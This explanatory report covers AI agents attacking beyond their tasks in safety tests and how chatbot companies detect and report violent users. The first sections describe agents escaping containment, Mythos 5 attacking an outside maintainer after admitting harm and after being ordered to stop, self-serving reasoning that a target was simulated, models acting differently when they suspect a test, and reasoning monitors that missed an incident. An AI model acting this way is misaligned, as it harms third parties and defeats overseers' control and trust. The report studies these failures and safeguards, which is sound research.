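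Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that in these tests OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected theirs to the internet, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. He thought the common failure was that nobody had been monitoring the agents.

### Replaying the incidents

AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that its target was a real person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated responses, so that nothing reached the internet. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted into that summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the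 test.

With about four additions, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it began to say more often than not that an attack would cause harm and was outside its task. But when it went back to work, it attacked just as often as before. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run they observed. They then added a section to the summary ordering it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

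When Anthropic replayed the software-repository incident, stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 much more likely to write that it was, but hardly changed what the model did. When the latest output included an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original approach, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

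The timing of the information may explain much of the difference. Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since. AISI put its information in a summary of earlier work, alongside older statements that contradicted it. An order to stop seems to work best when it is explicit and recent, which is a problem if nobody is watching the model at the time.

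AISI also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, the researchers looked at its written reasoning to see why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
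| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but this is less reassuring than the same result for Opus 5.5, because GPT-5.5 held back over practical obstacles that a more capable version might overcome. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.5.

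The low rates for the newer Claude models may not mean that their behaviour has improved. These models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct, and this suspicion generally led them not to attack. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated. It might have been more careful on the real internet.

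The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. In one of its own simulations, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and it reports a rate of about 30% for harmful behaviour by Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never tried to deliver malicious code. Neither set of figures is a good estimate of how often such behaviour would occur outside a test.

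Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's conduct as "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument they found supported the convenient answer that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that its training favoured finishing tasks. However, they had little information about that training, and a model's written reasoning may not show what caused its actions. Anthropic, which had access to the training data, found no single cause either.

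### What this could mean for a person with a harmful aim

These tests show how an attack could spread beyond what the attacker intended, although none of them involved someone who wanted to hurt anyone. A person who told an agent to break into one company might set off attacks on its suppliers, on strangers who run the same software, or on a company with a similar name. This would raise the average damage per attack, and the attacker might never find out about the other victims.

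An agent that goes too far can also ruin its user's plan. Unusual data transfers alerted AISI, which contained the incident within about an hour. An agent that opens fake accounts and contacts strangers leaves traces, so a person who has to keep an attack secret might be better off with a tool that takes less initiative. An attacker who doesn't expect to survive or escape would have less reason to care about such traces.

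The results weaken the case for relying on a model's own refusal to harm people as a safeguard. In AISI's replays, six of the seven models analysed often went ahead with an attack that they would have described as harmful to real people if asked. A company could therefore be too confident in a model because it answers direct moral questions correctly.

Other safeguards did better when Anthropic tested them against its incidents. The hacking filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and its new monitors, which can stop an agent while it works, reliably caught the behaviour. However, monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. All of these protections depend on the company running the model, so someone running an open-weight agent themselves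 would avoid them.

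## Detecting dangerous users and reporting them to the police

A company that runs a chatbot can read what its users write, so it may learn about a planned attack before anyone else does. Eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI closed the attacker's account but did not tell the police. The warning was harder to spot at the time than it seems in hindsight, because the company had to pick it out from the conversations of hundreds of millions of people.

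### Leakage to a chatbot

Attackers often tell someone what they intend. The *Safe School Initiative* (2002), a study of 37 attacks at American schools by the US Secret Service and Department of Education, found that in 81% of them at least one other person had known what the attacker was considering. That person was nearly always a friend, schoolmate or sibling. Adults seem to confide less. James Silver, Andre Simons and Sarah Craun examined 63 public shooters for the FBI in 2018 and found that seven of the eight under 18 had revealed a violent intention to someone, compared with about half of the adults. Schuurman and colleagues found that lone actors reveal specific plans even less often. People who notice worrying behaviour often don't report it to the police. In the FBI study, someone did so in only 41% of cases.

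Nobody seems to have measured whether people now disclose to chatbots what they once disclosed to other people. In the best-known cases, the attacker told both a chatbot and other people. The Pirkkala attacker used ChatGPT for nearly four months, but allegedly also sent his manifesto to WhatsApp groups. Van Rootselaar showed signs of her intentions on social media.

In spring 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones interviewed five leading practitioners of threat assessment, the work of judging whether a worrying person may attack and trying to prevent it. Several said serious cases involving chatbots were increasing. One had recently seen about half a dozen, most involving possible workplace violence. Their testimony is useful, but most spoke anonymously about confidential cases, and they see only people whom somebody has already noticed.

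Usually only the company that runs a chatbot can see a threat typed into it, whereas a friend who hears a threat can call the police and anyone who sees one on social media can report it. Sometimes even the company doesn't see the threat. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through business plans, which generally promise employers that OpenAI will look at their data only in exceptional circumstances. An employee with a grievance might well use such an account, and a source in the AI industry told Mother Jones that these accounts are often a "total blind spot".

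### How companies respond

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a procedure in which software scans conversations and account activity for signs of danger. Trained staff review whatever it flags, together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. Banned users may appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

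That threshold sounds much like the one OpenAI applied to Van Rootselaar in June 2025, but staff now interpret it more loosely. Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's AI minister that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for the company to make a referral, and that OpenAI would report Van Rootselaar's account if it discovered it today (O'Leary, 2026). The company had begun revising the criteria several months before the letter, and so before the attack. O'Leary mentions no review of accounts that were already banned, which might have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar to the police in time.

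The letter also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI had found Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public. One practitioner told Mother Jones that people often get around bans on various platforms. In a recent case, someone got around a ban, used a chatbot to write threats and sent them from at least ten email accounts. When a dangerous user gets around a ban, the company may know less about them than it did before.

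On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced more changes, due to begin within weeks. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents when it closes their child's account over violence, provided they had linked their own account to the child's.

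Less is known about how other companies decide when to contact the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about two users' conversations within six weeks but has published no threshold for doing so. In one case, a user in San Francisco had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. These are the cases that became public, so they don't show how often Anthropic contacts the police.

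### Published counts

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It has over 900 million weekly users (OpenAI, *An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026), so this is roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users. The company says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to an arrest (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026).

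OpenAI supported its claim with two news reports. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He must therefore have been detained in June, before the quarter in question began. His lawyer says he is innocent and complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life or led to the jailing of a man who would never have attacked anyone.

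OpenAI has not published how many accounts it bans for violence or how many chats it ends, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

OpenAI's figures on child abuse are much larger. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, and software can recognise known images by comparing them with a stored list. No such list exists for plans to kill people, and companies mostly decide for themselves whether to report them. In the same six months, governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of users' accounts and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI therefore volunteered information about possible violence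 more often in one quarter than governments requested account content in the previous two quarters.

### Why most alarms are false

Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 1 billion users and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 harmless people, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people flagged would be dangerous.

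Further checks can greatly improve this ratio. Suppose human reviewers correctly keep 80% of the true alarms and dismiss 99% of the false ones. Someone then looks for evidence outside the chats, such as an earlier threat to a colleague, and finds it for half of the remaining attackers and 2% of the other users still flagged.

| Stage | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Share who are dangerous |
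|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After automated flagging | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| After human review | 72 | 1,000 | 1 in 15 |
| After a search for outside evidence | 36 | 20 | nearly 2 in 3 |

The drawback of this improvement is that the final group leaves out 64 of the 100 attackers. To miss fewer of them, a company has to accept more false alarms. Reviewers' time is not the main obstacle, since reading 100,000 flagged conversations at 15 minutes each would take about a dozen full-time staff a year.

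The example probably overstates how well human review works, since it assumes that reviewers can correct most of the software's mistakes. Reviewers read the same words that misled the software, so a novelist's murder scene or a furious message about a former boss may mislead them too. Some dangerous questions also look ordinary. A Mother Jones reporter asked ChatGPT how to keep a rifle working reliably, as any sport shooter might, and it gave detailed tips.

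Evidence from outside the company is more valuable because its errors have different causes from those in the company's own evidence, but the company can rarely obtain it. A school, an employer or the police may know about an earlier threat, but to ask them, the company has to reveal whom it suspects. In this example, it would have to name about 1,000 people who were not planning anything in order to identify 36 who were.

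No AI company seems to have published the real error rates of its detectors. Some of the people counted here as false alarms would still need urgent help, because a person who isn't planning an attack may be suicidal or in a violent relationship.

### Laws and proposed laws

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. It would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation as soon as a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) gives the maximum fine for the most serious offences as 5% of a company's worldwide revenue or 20 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater. The law firm expected the rules to take years to come into force even if Parliament passed the bill quickly.

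The bill would not oblige companies to report users to the police. Instead, they would have to publish "the criteria and processes, if any" by which they decide whether to do so, according to the law professor Michael Geist (2026), who had argued for this approach. A new regulator could also issue guidance on when to contact the police, as the legal network GALA notes. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

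A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companion chatbots to have safety protocols and to refer minors in crisis to help, and Texas has banned AI systems that encourage self-harm or violence, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. These laws mainly govern how a chatbot treats its user. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, argues for a law requiring online services to report serious threats after experts have screened them. It accepts that such a law might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it was unclear whether the threat was credible and imminent.

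The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. In Britain, many standalone chatbots fall outside the online safety rules altogether, according to Dukić and colleagues.

Courts may impose a duty to warn on AI companies before legislatures do. British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on such a duty, which no court has ever applied to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). The South Korean lawyer Jung Ho-sun (2026) argues that such claims may discourage companies from searching for dangerous users, because searching may give them more responsibility than never looking. A company that searches may then be sued for negligence if it fails to report someone, or for breach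 of privacy if it does.

### The dispute over reporting more users

The argument for reporting more people is that an early warning does little harm compared with a massacre. Police who receive a name can check whether the person owns guns or has threatened anyone before. However, police had already dealt with Van Rootselaar several times, so it is hard to know whether another report would have stopped her.

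Opponents worry most about privacy. People tell chatbots things that they would not post in public, and Geist warns that applying social media rules to these conversations would revive a kind of surveillance that Canada had earlier rejected. A commentary in the Epoch Times, republished by a Canadian civil-liberties group, argues that vague duties and large fines would push companies to monitor more conversations and report more of them as a precaution. In the invented example, if the company skipped human review and reported everyone its software flagged, the police would receive the names of 100,000 innocent people instead of 1,000, and would learn about only 18 more attackers.

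A wrongful report can also lead to physical harm. Police who arrive expecting a killer may frighten someone who is confused or suicidal, and the encounter can turn violent. Michael German, a former FBI agent who investigated extremists, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms", and that police have often responded badly to genuine reports. He still thinks AI companies should be liable when their products encourage violence.

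Users who fear being reported may stop talking about violent thoughts, including users whom a conversation would have calmed. No study seems to have tested this with chatbots, but there is some evidence from psychotherapy. Many American states require therapists to act when a patient threatens someone. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared states over time and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have kept their violent thoughts to themselves, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. Other differences between the states could explain some of the result, and it may not apply to chatbots. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that more reporting reduces violence.

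Stricter reporting would probably also push some careful planners towards open-weight models, which no company monitors. It would still catch impulsive or careless people.

### Help before punishment

Threat-assessment practitioners generally want to intervene before a crime is committed. Someone who has described a violent fantasy has often broken no law, so the police may have no grounds for an arrest and may simply leave. A threat-assessment team, which includes people with mental health and police experience, gathers information from those around the person and decides what might lower the danger, such as treatment, help with a dispute at work, or removing access to guns. Many mass shooters are suicidal, which gives the team a problem it can treat even when it can't tell whether an attack is likely.

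This approach also makes false alarms less harmful. Offering support to 1,000 people who don't need it wastes time and may offend some of them, but sending armed police to their homes could get someone killed. A company could therefore offer help on much weaker evidence than it would need for a police report. Dukić and colleagues similarly recommend ways of referring users to support before the danger is imminent, in addition to refusals and bans. They want prevention specialists to help design any such system and independent researchers to evaluate it.

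The best evidence for threat assessment comes from schools. Dewey Cornell, Korrie Allen and Xitao Fan (2012) randomly assigned 40 schools in Virginia to adopt a threat-assessment procedure or wait a year. In schools that used the procedure, students who made threats were more likely to receive counselling and less likely to get a long suspension. The trial could not show whether the procedure prevented attacks, because attacks were too rare. School staff also know their students and see them every day, while an AI company may have only a user's email address and a record of what they typed.

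A person who is determined to kill can refuse voluntary help, so practitioners also want the police involved when someone appears to be about to attack. They criticize companies for too often taking no further action after banning a user. A Canadian law-enforcement source told Mother Jones that closing Van Rootselaar's account looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk, since it left her free to use another chatbot.
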